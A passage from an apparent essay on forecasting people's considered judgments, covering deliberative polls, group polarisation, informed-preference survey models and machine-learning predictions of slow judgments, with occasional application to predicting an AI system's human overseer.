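The people in the room also influence one another. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in separate groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two sides were further apart than before.

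Members of each group also agreed with one another more. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found that their anonymous answers had become more extreme and more alike too, which suggests they weren't agreeing only to avoid conflict. The experiment suggests that the judgment people reach after deliberating with allies is a poor guide to the one they would reach with opponents. It doesn't show what the same person would have concluded in a different group, because nobody placed Boulder's liberals in conservative groups.

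Discussion can also push groups in a predictable direction. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports on more than 500 mock juries, formed from over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favored before deliberating. Schkade and his co-authors think that arguments for a higher award have an inherent rhetorical advantage. The no-change forecast would be too low here, but a forecaster who knows about the shift can raise the estimate.

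Deliberative polls are designed to keep groups from distorting their members' opinions. Researchers who helped develop the method looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The data covered 139 issues and 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each group's answers before and after deliberation.

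| Possible distortion | What would happen | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Members' answers become more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | 0.022 in the opposite direction |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards the initial average of its men, its better educated or its richer members | 44.7% to 48.5% | Between 0.015 away and 0.008 towards |

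If groups had moved at random, each share would have been about 50 percent. All the differences from 50 are small, though several are statistically significant because there are so many cases. Participants did change their answers. The average person moved by 0.203, or two points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average of a whole poll moved by 0.092. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

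The most obvious reason for the contrast with Colorado is the composition of the groups. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments will favour the liberal side, and a member who wants approval can get it by agreeing. Random assignment makes such one-sided groups rare. If a group does lean one way, the briefing and the experts supply the arguments its members lack, and the moderator makes sure the group discusses them. Participants in a deliberative poll also don't have to agree on a verdict, and organisers discourage shows of hands, which would let waverers see where the majority stands. Juries and citizens' assemblies lack that last protection because they have to reach a decision together.

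It is harder to say which of these features matters. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises three randomised experiments in the United States. The researchers found little evidence that a group's ideological or demographic make-up affected its members' opinions after the discussion. Changing the group's size, making members' survey answers public, and telling moderators to be active or passive made no difference either.

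The finding on composition and the Colorado experiment could both be right, despite their apparent contradiction, if composition matters only when nearly everyone in the room agrees. Few randomly formed groups would be as one-sided as a group from Boulder. J-PAL notes that the experiments could not isolate which features of the events prevented conformity. Every group in the comparison of moderators had a moderator of some kind, so the result doesn't show that a group could do without one.

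The averages from the 21 polls are also weaker evidence of repeatability than they look. Suppose that, on the same issue, one group moves 0.1 towards the nearer extreme and another moves 0.1 away from it. The average shift is zero, but each person's considered judgment depended on which group they were in. Something like this seems to have happened in the online event for American students, where Goyal and colleagues found that groups shifted towards whichever side their discussion had favoured.

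The 21-poll analysis also compared groups only before and after deliberation, without comparing them with controls. In the Meta forums, the controls' answers grew more alike on nearly every question without any discussion, so the slight homogenisation in the polls may not come from deliberation. Random changes in answers would also make groups look slightly more moderate the second time, which could hide a little real polarisation. A tendency to polarise as strong as the one in Colorado would probably still have shown up across 2,601 cases.

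### Separate panels on the same question

The eight Texas utility polls come closest to repeating a deliberative poll. The first took place in Corpus Christi in the early summer of 1996 and the last in Dallas in October 1998, and each sampled a different utility's customers. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, from Virtus Energy Research Associates, describes "strikingly consistent trends" across the polls, with strong support for renewable energy and energy efficiency in every one.

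According to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, the share of participants in Houston, for example, who wanted their utility to offer more energy-efficiency programmes rose from 48 to 64 percent. The share who wanted it to use "much more" renewable energy, the strongest option, rose from 33 to 53 percent. Anyone who had seen the first few polls could probably have predicted which way opinion would move in the later ones.

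Polls with consistent trends can still produce different percentages, though, and a utility planning a wind farm would want to know whether support would be 60 or 80 percent. The eight polls also used one method in one state within two and a half years, so they are a better test of whether results hold with a different sample than with a different process.

The two Canadian assemblies on electoral reform differed in more ways, and their results agreed less. Both rejected first past the post by wide margins, but British Columbia's members chose the single transferable vote and Ontario's chose the mixed member proportional system. A forecast of the second assembly based on the first would have been right that members wanted change but wrong about which system they preferred. The provinces differ, so each assembly may have chosen well for its own. But the assemblies also had different teachers,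 hearings and members, and two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences led to the different choices.

In New Haven, the researchers varied the order of discussion among participants who all lived in the same area. By the end of the weekend, those who discussed the airport first and those who discussed it second gave almost the same average answer on local control of tax revenue (0.23 and 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1). Their averages differed more on compulsory sharing (0.43 and 0.34) and most on airport expansion (0.34 and 0.53).

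Even the airport gap is weak evidence that order mattered. The two halves started 0.08 apart, and their average changes differed by 0.11. With individual changes as varied as those in New Haven, a difference of that size is only about one standard error (0.61 × √(1/64 + 1/68) ≈ 0.11), so chance alone would often produce it.

None of these comparisons was designed to vary the briefing, though changing it is probably the easiest way for an organiser to change a result. Democrats in Dallas turned against several expensive programmes partly because they worried about the national debt. More of them might have stayed in favour if the briefing had never mentioned the debt, and fewer if it had opened with it. Advisory boards are meant to keep such choices from biasing a result, but two honest boards could still disagree about what a balanced briefing should contain.

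### Ten months and a year later

As time passes, people hear news and forget things. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Dallas participants and their control group again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined the answers to the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives participants' average scores. The last column divides the change remaining after ten months by the change over the weekend.

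| Subject | Before | After the weekend | July 2020 | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | Nearly all |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

By July 2020, most of the movement on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared. A third of the overall shift remained, but that also appeared to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants' changes with those of the controls over the same ten months. On every subject except health care, participants' averages were closer to their initial answers than to their considered judgments, so the initial answers would have been the better forecast.

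Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines a poll held to advise a government. They argue that such a poll is valuable because it shows what people think when the issues are fresh and they have just weighed the competing arguments. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and media. These participants also lived through a bitter presidential campaign, and then a pandemic.

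The defence is reasonable, but it leaves open what kind of change the reversal was. Someone who has forgotten an argument is giving something like an initial answer again, while someone who has since heard a better argument on the other side may be giving a new considered judgment. The follow-up survey can't show which of these happened. An overseer who rejected the transfer of the customer records in March after studying the contract, then approved it in December, may have learned that the provider improved its terms, or may have forgotten the clause that worried her.

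Opinions don't always revert so far. Nearly three months after Europolis, participants had kept about half of their increase in concern about immigration and almost all of their increase in concern about climate change. But three months is much shorter than ten, and these participants didn't go home to a presidential campaign, so we can't tell from the two events how quickly the effects of deliberation usually fade.

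The Dallas participants' voting intentions, unlike their policy views, still differed sharply from those of the controls a year later. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of the participants who answered intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent among the controls. Biden led by 28 points among the participants and 4 among the controls, even though nobody had deliberated about the candidates.

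Part of that gap existed before the event. Participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the controls on the ten-point score, and the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among them. To allow for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues built a model that predicted the controls' voting intentions from their characteristics and opinions in 2019, then applied it to the participants. The model worked well for most participants, but those who had started between 3 and 5 on the policy score favoured Biden more than it predicted.

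Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They also became better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, and all of that improvement came in the ten months after the event, which suggests that they had started to pay attention on their own. The explanation is plausible, but people who accept an invitation to a weekend of politics may differ from controls in ways that the 2019 survey didn't measure. The October survey also left out the policy questions, so it can't show whether policy views had changed again by the time people voted.

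### The highest score a forecaster can expect

Statisticians describe how repeatable a measurement is by its *reliability*, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same people under the same conditions. A reliability of 1 means that repeating the measurement would put everyone in exactly the same relative position, and 0 means that the first result says nothing about the second. The reliabilities of a forecast and of the outcome limit how well the two can agree:

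highest expected correlation = √(reliability of forecast × reliability of outcome)

The formula follows from treating each score as a stable part plus random noise. Reliability is the stable part's share of the score's variance. Noise in the forecast is uncorrelated with noise in the outcome, so only the stable parts can make the two scores correlate. If those parts match perfectly, the correlation is the product of the stable parts' standard deviations divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, which equals the square root above.

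Suppose, for illustration, that people's considered judgments have a reliability of 0.64, and that a model's forecasts of them have a reliability of 0.81 because its answers vary somewhat from run to run. The highest correlation to expect between the forecasts and the judgments is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. A model that scored 0.70 would be close to that maximum, even though it would account for only about half of the variation in people's answers (0.70² = 0.49). Averaging many runs might bring the forecasts' reliability close to 1, which would raise the maximum to about 0.80. Raising it further would require measuring the considered judgments more reliably, for example by asking several questions about each issue.

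The ceiling holds only on average, so a forecast can beat it by luck in a small sample. A forecast can also beat the ceiling if it shares noise with the outcome. If someone misreads a question the same way before and after a weekend of deliberation, a forecast based on the first answer will get credit for predicting the misreading.

Real reliabilities may be well below 0.64. Among the Meta controls, who answered twice without deliberating, the rank correlations between the two answers were 0.296 in 2022 and 0.385 in 2023. If ratings roughly followed a bell curve, these would correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.45 and 0.57. If considered judgments were no more reliable than that, the expected correlation between them and even a noise-free forecast would be at most 0.67 in the first forum and 0.75 in the second.

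It is hard to find out whether considered judgments are more reliable than initial answers, because nobody can study a question for the first time twice. Asking the same people again a month later can't separate noise from the effects of forgetting and news, and asking two similar people can't separate it from the differences between them. Reliability also depends on how the deliberation is repeated, and will be highest if the briefing, the group and the date all stay the same. A builder who wants a predictable target therefore has a reason to specify the process in detail, but the answers could then be consistent only because the briefing is always slanted the same way.

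Overseers mostly answer yes or no, so the ceiling on predicting their answers is easier to express as a percentage. Suppose an overseer who reviewed the same requests twice, independently, would give the same answer 90 percent of the time. The best possible predictor picks the answer she would give more often on each request. If she is equally inconsistent on every request, the predictor will match any one review about 95 percent of the time. If she always gives the same answer on four-fifths of the requests and answers the rest as if by coin toss, it will match 90 percent of the time. Further training can't remove the remaining errors, because they come from the overseer's own inconsistency.

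## Survey models of what an informed public would think

The oldest way to forecast considered opinion uses the answers of people who already know a good deal about the question before any deliberation. If well-informed renters support a housing plan more often than poorly informed renters do, the poorly informed renters might support it more if they learned what the others know. An *informed-preference model* applies this reasoning to a whole population. It is a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once, and it needs only an ordinary survey.

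### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

The survey has to record each person's opinion, their demographic details and their score on a short political quiz. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, gives examples of American quiz questions, such as who the Speaker of the House is, which party controls each house of Congress and how the budget deficit has changed. With a single demographic characteristic, the simplest version of the model is:

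support = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *d*(*K* × *X*)

- *Support* is the probability that a person says yes to the proposal.
- *K* is the person's knowledge score, from 0 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right).
- *X* is the characteristic, here 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners.
- *a* is support among homeowners who score 0.
- *b* is the difference in support between homeowners who score 1 and those who score 0.
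- *c* is the gap between renters and homeowners when both score 0.
- *d* is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of knowledge differs between renters and homeowners.

Without the interaction term, the model could only show knowledge moving both groups in the same direction. Published models include many more characteristics and usually use logistic or probit regression, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

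Researchers estimate the coefficients from the answers people actually gave. Then they set *K* to 1 for everybody, leave the other characteristics alone and average the new predictions. Take an invented survey of 1,000 people about a plan to allow taller buildings:

| Group | People | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners, *K* = 1 | 400 | 40% |
| Homeowners, *K* = 0 | 100 | 60% |
| Renters, *K* = 1 | 100 | 80% |
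| Renters, *K* = 0 | 400 | 50% |

Here the equation is support = 0.60 − 0.20*K* − 0.10*X* + 0.50(*K* × *X*). In the actual survey, 500 people, or 50 percent, support the plan. With *K* set to 1, the model predicts support from 40 percent of the 500 homeowners and 80 percent of the 500 renters, or 60 percent overall.

Counting only the answers of the well informed would have given 48 percent, because four-fifths of them are homeowners. As Ahlstrom-Vij explains, the political scientist Scott Althaus objects for the same reason to polls that screen out people who know too little. Those who pass may be informed, but they probably don't represent everyone else.

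In the example, learning moves the 100 poorly informed homeowners down by 20 points and the 400 poorly informed renters up by 30, and does not change the other 500 people. The average individual shift regardless of direction, or gross effect, is 14 points, while the net effect on the whole population is a rise of 10 points.

### Elections, policies and single facts

*Uninformed votes* (1996), by the political scientist Larry Bartels, used survey data from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to test the two usual arguments that voters' ignorance does little harm. The first is that cues make up for missing information, and the second is that individual errors cancel out.

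Neither held up. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's estimate for a fully informed voter of the same kind. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have if everyone had been fully informed. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels puts voters' actual choices about halfway between informed choices and coin tosses.

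Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, studied policy opinions using questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys. He found that ordinary polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were well informed.

Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in the simulations in Althaus's 2003 book, setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum moved collective opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points and individual opinions by 12.8. It changed which side was ahead on nearly half of the questions about governance. Simulated opinion was less conservative than actual opinion on social and environmental issues, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

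The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij, who wants governments to consider using the method to decide elections, applied it to the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. The data came from 2,194 people in the 2017 British Election Study, who had answered six knowledge questions. Modeled support for remaining rose from 49.4 percent to 54.5 percent, enough to reverse the result within the sample.

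All these models measure general political knowledge, which may have little to do with the question at hand. Someone who can name every Supreme Court justice may not know how much the government spends on foreign aid. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) therefore studied knowledge of specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. He analysed ordinary surveys and also ran survey experiments that gave facts to randomly chosen respondents, so differences in schooling or interest in politics can't explain the experimental results.

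Gilens found that such facts significantly influenced people's opinions, and that measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture the effect. The influence was greatest among people with the most general knowledge. This is a problem for the standard model, which treats those people's current answers as the informed ones. If one relevant number would change their minds too, then their current answers are the wrong standard for informed opinion.

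### Sturgis's comparison with a deliberative poll

One way to check the model is to see whether deliberation moves opinion to the model's estimates. In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) used the same sample of respondents to compare estimates from deliberative polling with estimates from the regression approach of Bartels, Althaus, and the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who developed widely used knowledge scales. If the methods had been applied to separate samples, a disagreement between them might only have reflected who was in each sample.

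Under both methods, knowledge appeared to strongly influence individual opinions across a range of prominent policy areas. Collective opinion usually moved modestly, which Sturgis attributes to individual shifts cancelling out, but it moved substantially on "a significant minority of issues". He found the two sets of estimates broadly similar and took this as some support for both methods.

That is a reasonable inference, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A regression can misclassify an enthusiast's opinion as an informed one, while the result of a deliberative poll depends on which briefing and experts the organisers choose. These errors are unlikely to match across many questions by chance, but they could have a common source. People who do well on political quizzes may follow the same experts as the people who write the briefings. The results of both methods would then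 be biased towards whatever those experts believed at the time.

Broad similarity is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose deliberation shifts opinion by 2 points on four questions and by 16 on a fifth. A model that always predicts a 3-point shift in the right direction will be off by one point on the first four, and a forecast of no change will be off by two. Both will miss the fifth by at least 13 points, and that is the question on which people would most want a forecast. The model is therefore worth using only if it can identify the minority of issues on which opinion moves a lot and predict the direction correctly. Broad similarity across all the issues doesn't show whether it can.

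Relative to individual change, collective change does look similar in the two literatures. The shift in collective opinion was about half the size of the average individual shift in Althaus's simulations (6.5 against 12.8 points), and a little under half in the 21 deliberative polls that researchers checked for polarisation. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the simulations measure probabilities of support and the polls measure positions on a scale. Individual changes in the polls also include the random variation that appears whenever people answer twice, which the model's predictions leave out.

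Sturgis compared estimates of public opinion, and a model could get those right but be of little help in predicting one overseer's informed opinion. The standard model predicts that opinion from a person's demographic profile and ignores what the person said. In the housing example, it gives a predicted probability of 80 percent both to a poorly informed renter who supports the plan and to one who opposes it.

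### What the Australian republic poll adds

Another deliberative poll suggests that ignoring people's initial answers discards a lot of useful information. In November 1999, Australians voted on replacing the Queen and governor-general with a president chosen by parliament. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, analysed a deliberative poll of 347 people held two weeks earlier. Support among participants rose from 57 to 73 percent over the weekend, though only 45 percent of voters nationwide then voted Yes.

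They related each participant's change in opinion to that participant's initial answer, the initial opinion of their small group, and their score on a knowledge quiz at the end. This analysis tests some of the same assumptions as an informed-preference model, but it isn't one, because it uses answers from after the event.

Changes in opinion were related to knowledge, as an informed-preference model would predict. The estimates imply that a participant with a perfect final knowledge score would have moved 34 percentage points further towards Yes than one with a score of zero. As in other polls, though, final scores are an imperfect measure of what people learned.

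The initial answer mattered about as much. Among people with the same final knowledge and in similar groups, those who first said Yes were still about 32 points more likely to say Yes at the end than those who first said No (the coefficient on the initial answer was −0.676, and 1 − 0.676 = 0.324). Luskin and colleagues couldn't explain the changes by participants' social background. A model using only Australians' age, income and schooling could at best have predicted a general shift towards Yes, but not reliably who would shift.

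The Australian figures also show that being fully informed differs from having deliberated. At the end of the weekend, participants answered an average of 78 percent of the questions about the referendum correctly. If support kept rising with knowledge at the same rate, perfect scores for everyone would raise it by another 7 or 8 points, to about 80 percent. A model with *K* set to 1 could therefore correctly predict support among a fully informed public and still overestimate support after a weekend of deliberation.

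### Whether knowledge makes the difference

The most serious problem with informed-preference models is that people aren't assigned their knowledge at random. They may have learned about an issue because they already cared about one side of it. In the housing example, suppose 50 of the 100 well-informed renters already wanted taller buildings, joined a campaign for them, and learned the facts there. All 50 support the plan, while the other well-informed renters support it by 60 to 40. An ordinary renter who learned the same facts would have a 60 percent chance of supporting the plan, rather than 80. If everyone were informed, overall support would be 52 percent instead of the model's 60, so most of the apparent effect of knowledge would come from who joined the campaign.

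Researchers respond by controlling for more characteristics, so that they compare people who are alike in more ways. Althaus's models control for education, income, race, religion, party, union membership and more. But nobody can measure every reason for following an issue, and Ahlstrom-Vij points out that controlling for everything in a person's political outlook, including their attitudes, would rule out any effect of information in advance. He would leave out even some strong predictors of opinion, such as authoritarian tendencies, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether those tendencies develop. Researchers have to decide which characteristics would stay the same if a person knew more, because they can't determine this from the survey data.

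A related doubt is that a high quiz score may indicate interest in politics, years of schooling or general mental ability as much as political knowledge. Controlling for education partly addresses this. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that people who can name several foreign leaders probably know a great deal else about politics, and that scores on quizzes as short as five questions correlate with how informed people seem to interviewers and how much they participate in politics. He also notes that Althaus found larger effects among groups that tend to know less, such as people who left high school early.

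These replies give good reason to think that the quizzes identify people who know about politics, but weaker reason to think that this knowledge causes the difference in opinion, since interest in politics would produce the same pattern. The effects are larger among less informed groups partly because the model moves low scores further towards the maximum and leaves perfect scores unchanged.

Gilens's experiments avoid both problems, but they test a much smaller treatment, because a researcher can randomly assign one fact about foreign aid but not a lifetime of reading about politics. A single fact may also not change opinions. Someone who accepts that crime has fallen can still support long prison sentences, perhaps because they believe the sentences reduced crime.

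### Facts without an exchange of reasons

People in a deliberative poll hear arguments and answer them, while an informed-preference model only raises their knowledge score. The model might therefore miss some of the change seen in the Australian poll. Before the weekend, 51.5 percent of participants most wanted a president elected directly by the people, and 21 percent preferred the version on the ballot. Afterwards, 20.5 percent preferred direct election and 64 percent the ballot version.

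Some of this involved correcting errors. The share who thought a republic would have to change its flag fell from 59 to 8 percent. But Luskin and colleagues suggest that people abandoned direct election mainly because they came to believe it would make the presidency political. Participants also came to care more about avoiding that, as the share who wanted a president from outside politics rose from 53 to 88 percent. A quiz about who holds which office doesn't measure whether someone has considered this argument.

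The model partly accounts for reasons, because well-informed people have usually heard the main arguments as well as the facts, and their opinions reflect both. If most Australians who followed the republic debate had already turned against direct election for this reason, a regression would have detected the effect without any information about its cause. It can't detect the effect of an argument that informed people haven't yet heard, or of one that persuades people only when they hear it from someone whose situation differs from their own.

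According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus reverses the objection, arguing that the model comes closer than a weekend of deliberation to what an informed public would think. He thinks that being informed includes ways of thinking and background knowledge that shape how a person takes in anything new. People need more than a couple of days to acquire these, so he doubts that deliberative polls produce informed participants in this sense.

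He may be right about the public as a whole. But to predict considered judgments, rather than the views of an ideally informed person, a forecaster has to predict what people will conclude after the study they actually do. An overseer who spends an afternoon studying a contract, for example, won't gain the knowledge that comes from ten years of working with contracts.

### When almost nobody is informed yet

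An informed-preference model needs data from informed people, and on a new question there may be hardly any. After a decade of campaigning and a televised constitutional convention, the Australians in the republic poll still averaged 39 percent correct on five questions about the proposal and the existing system. Blind guessing would have averaged 27 percent. If people either knew an answer or guessed, they knew only about one answer in six ((0.39 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.16).

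Only 16 percent knew how the prime minister could remove the new president, so at most about 55 of the 347 participants could have answered all five questions correctly, and some of them would have done so by luck.

Having few well-informed people in a group can make a forecast very unreliable. In the housing example, the estimate for all 500 renters rests on the 100 who are well informed. If those 100 are a random sample of what informed renters would think, the standard error of their 80 percent support is 4 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04). With only five well-informed renters, it would be 18 points. Since renters are half the population, that alone would give the overall forecast a standard error of 9 points, almost as large as the shift the model predicts. If no renter had a perfect score, the model would have to extend the trend among people with low scores to a score of 1, and the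 forecast would depend more on the shape of the equation than on anyone's opinion.

The few people who know about a new question are the least likely to resemble everyone else. They tend to be campaigners, lobbyists and people whose jobs depend on the outcome. As a question becomes familiar, ordinary people learn about it too, so it becomes fairer to compare informed and uninformed people of the same kind.

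Researchers can instead use knowledge of a wider subject. In *Attitudes to biotechnology*, Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005) set out to estimate what a better-informed public would think about the field, and note that scientific literacy is generally low. People who understand basic genetics might be a reasonable guide to informed opinion on a new genetic test. But Gilens's finding matters more as questions become more specific, because general knowledge is a poor substitute for the particular fact that would change people's minds.

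The request to move old customer records to a provider abroad is an extreme case, because the only people who have read the contract may be the provider's sales staff and one colleague in the legal department. A model can't learn much about informed overseers from them. It could learn more from earlier requests that overseers had studied properly, but only as far as the new contract resembles the old ones.

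## Machine predictions of considered answers

A survey regression needs data from people who already know about the question. Machine learning might work with less information, such as a person's quick first reaction or a one-line description of who they are. Researchers have trained algorithms to predict slow answers from quick ones, compared how chatbots and deliberative polls shift opinions, and used language models to simulate an entire poll. Any such prediction should be compared with a forecast of no change, which takes almost no effort to make.

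### The forecast to beat

A simple way to score a forecast against the no-change forecast is to compare their errors:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / no-change forecast's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that is only as accurate as repeating the initial answer has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. In Dallas, Democrats' support for giving every newborn a bond fell from 62 to 21 percent, so a no-change forecast missed by 41 points. A forecast of 40 percent would have missed by 19, for a skill of 0.54. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty barely moved, so almost any forecast except no change would have scored far below zero. A fair test therefore covers many questions and adds up the errors before dividing the forecast's total by the no-change total.

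The no-change forecast is easier to beat when the task is to predict individual ratings. Suppose that initial answers and considered judgments have the same average and the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between them is ρ. Three simple forecasts then have these average squared errors:

- Repeating each person's initial answer: 2(1 − ρ)σ²
- Predicting the group's average for everyone: σ²
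- Starting from the group's average and adding ρ times the person's initial distance from it: (1 − ρ²)σ²

Repeating the initial answer beats predicting the average only if ρ is above 0.5. Among people who deliberated in the two Meta forums, the typical rank correlations of 0.248 and 0.327 would correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.38 and 0.49 if ratings roughly followed a bell curve. With ρ at 0.38, the error would be 1.24σ² for repeating each person's initial answer, σ² for predicting the average for everyone, and 0.86σ² for moving each answer most of the way towards the average. If the average was 5 and someone had first answered 9, the best guess would have been about 6.5.

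A complicated model could therefore beat the no-change forecast just by learning to pull extreme answers towards the middle. To show that it has learned anything else, it has to beat the forecast that does this directly.

Yes-or-no answers leave less room for improvement, because far fewer people switch sides than change their rating.

The no-change forecast also has a drawback, because it requires asking the overseer for her initial answer. She can give one in half a minute, but the request still interrupts her. A predictor that doesn't need her initial answer could be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate.

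### Learning slow answers from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what a person would conclude after several minutes of work. They were interested in judgments that can take hours, such as whether a lecture is accurate. Collecting millions of these judgments to train an algorithm would be far too expensive, but quick guesses are cheap. They hoped an algorithm could learn mostly from quick guesses, with a small number of slow judgments to show how the two differ.

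Participants did two tasks. In the estimation task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up. For example, they judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15 million. In the fact-checking task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. In both tasks, they answered with a probability from 0 to 1.

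Each person answered every question three times. For estimation, they had 15 seconds to give a first answer, 60 more to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. For fact-checking, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The last answer was the slow judgment that the algorithms had to predict. It is a small-scale considered judgment, reached by private study without discussion.

The volunteers, recruited through social media, made 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements. In each task, half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer.

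Evans and colleagues scored each algorithm by its mean squared error, so lower scores are better. If someone's slow judgment was 0.8 and the algorithm predicted 0.5, the squared error was 0.09. In some runs, they hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms to imitate a project that could collect only a few. In the table, "all" means that the algorithms trained on every slow judgment outside the test set, and "3%" means that they trained on about 3 percent of those judgments.

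| Method | Estimation: all | Estimation: 3% | Fact-checking: all | Fact-checking: 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
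| Neural network, steady change over time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Predict the truth with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Matrix factorisation and nearest neighbours, two standard ways of recommending films, predict one person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The simpler regression pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored who was answering and what the question was about. It still had the lowest error on both tasks when it could use all the slow judgments. Its error was 29 percent lower than that of always predicting 0.5 on estimation, and 10 percent lower on fact-checking.

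With nearly all the slow judgments removed, the best algorithm in each column still kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over a constant guess of 0.5. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few slow judgments, but less impressive if the quick answers were already close to the slow ones.

The last two rows come from methods that were given the correct answers. Predicting that everyone would be certain of the truth was much worse than always predicting 0.5, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong. A system that has the right answer can therefore still be bad at predicting what its overseer will say. But on fact-checking, a method that adjusted for how people typically respond to true and false statements beat every algorithm that wasn't given the correct answers. A model that could identify the true statements would have improved the predictions, and language models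 have become much better at this since 2018.

Evans and colleagues compared their algorithms with a constant guess of 0.5, not with the no-change forecast. Their algorithms usually couldn't have used that forecast, because the researchers hid the person's quick answer to the same question in about 80 percent of test cases and always hid the middle answer. The task was therefore mostly to predict someone's slow judgment from other people's answers and that person's answers to other questions. The data are public in the *Predicting Slow Judgments* code repository, so anyone could calculate how well the quick answers alone predict the slow ones.

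The no-change forecast would probably have done well when people were confident from the start, because confident quick answers were less likely to change. Many people, however, began at 0.5 and then moved towards certainty in either direction. An overseer's confidence could therefore help a predictor decide when to rely on her initial answer. The experiment can't show whether this holds for questions that take an afternoon to answer, or for people who are confidently mistaken about something unfamiliar.

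Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were inadequate for testing such algorithms. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. People could also stop early, so some "slow" judgments took only 30 seconds. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the most accurate two-thirds may not have differed in skill at all, which left the algorithms little to learn about individuals. The answers also carried little information, because many questions were so easy that people were almost certain or so hard that they answered near 0.5.

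With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms learned almost nothing from the questions themselves and couldn't tell from the wording which ones people would find difficult. This is the most serious problem for predicting an overseer because, as Evans and colleagues point out, a model that relies on other people's answers to a question can't make predictions about a question nobody has answered.

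The research organisation Ought ran the project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to help with that situation. Ought's page *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a trustworthy system should recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously, for example by asking a human for guidance. Ought later discontinued the web app that collected the answers. Evans and colleagues had recommended a much larger dataset, or a task where language models already trained on other text would be useful. Both of the more recent experiments below use such models, though neither repeats the 2018 test.

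### Chatbots and deliberative polls

If talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll, a ten-minute conversation might predict what they would think after a weekend of deliberation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) collected the data needed to explore this in *DeliberationBench*, but their purpose was to find a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence on its users is acceptable. People disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes, but they might agree that its influence should resemble that of a fair process. Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polling as that process.

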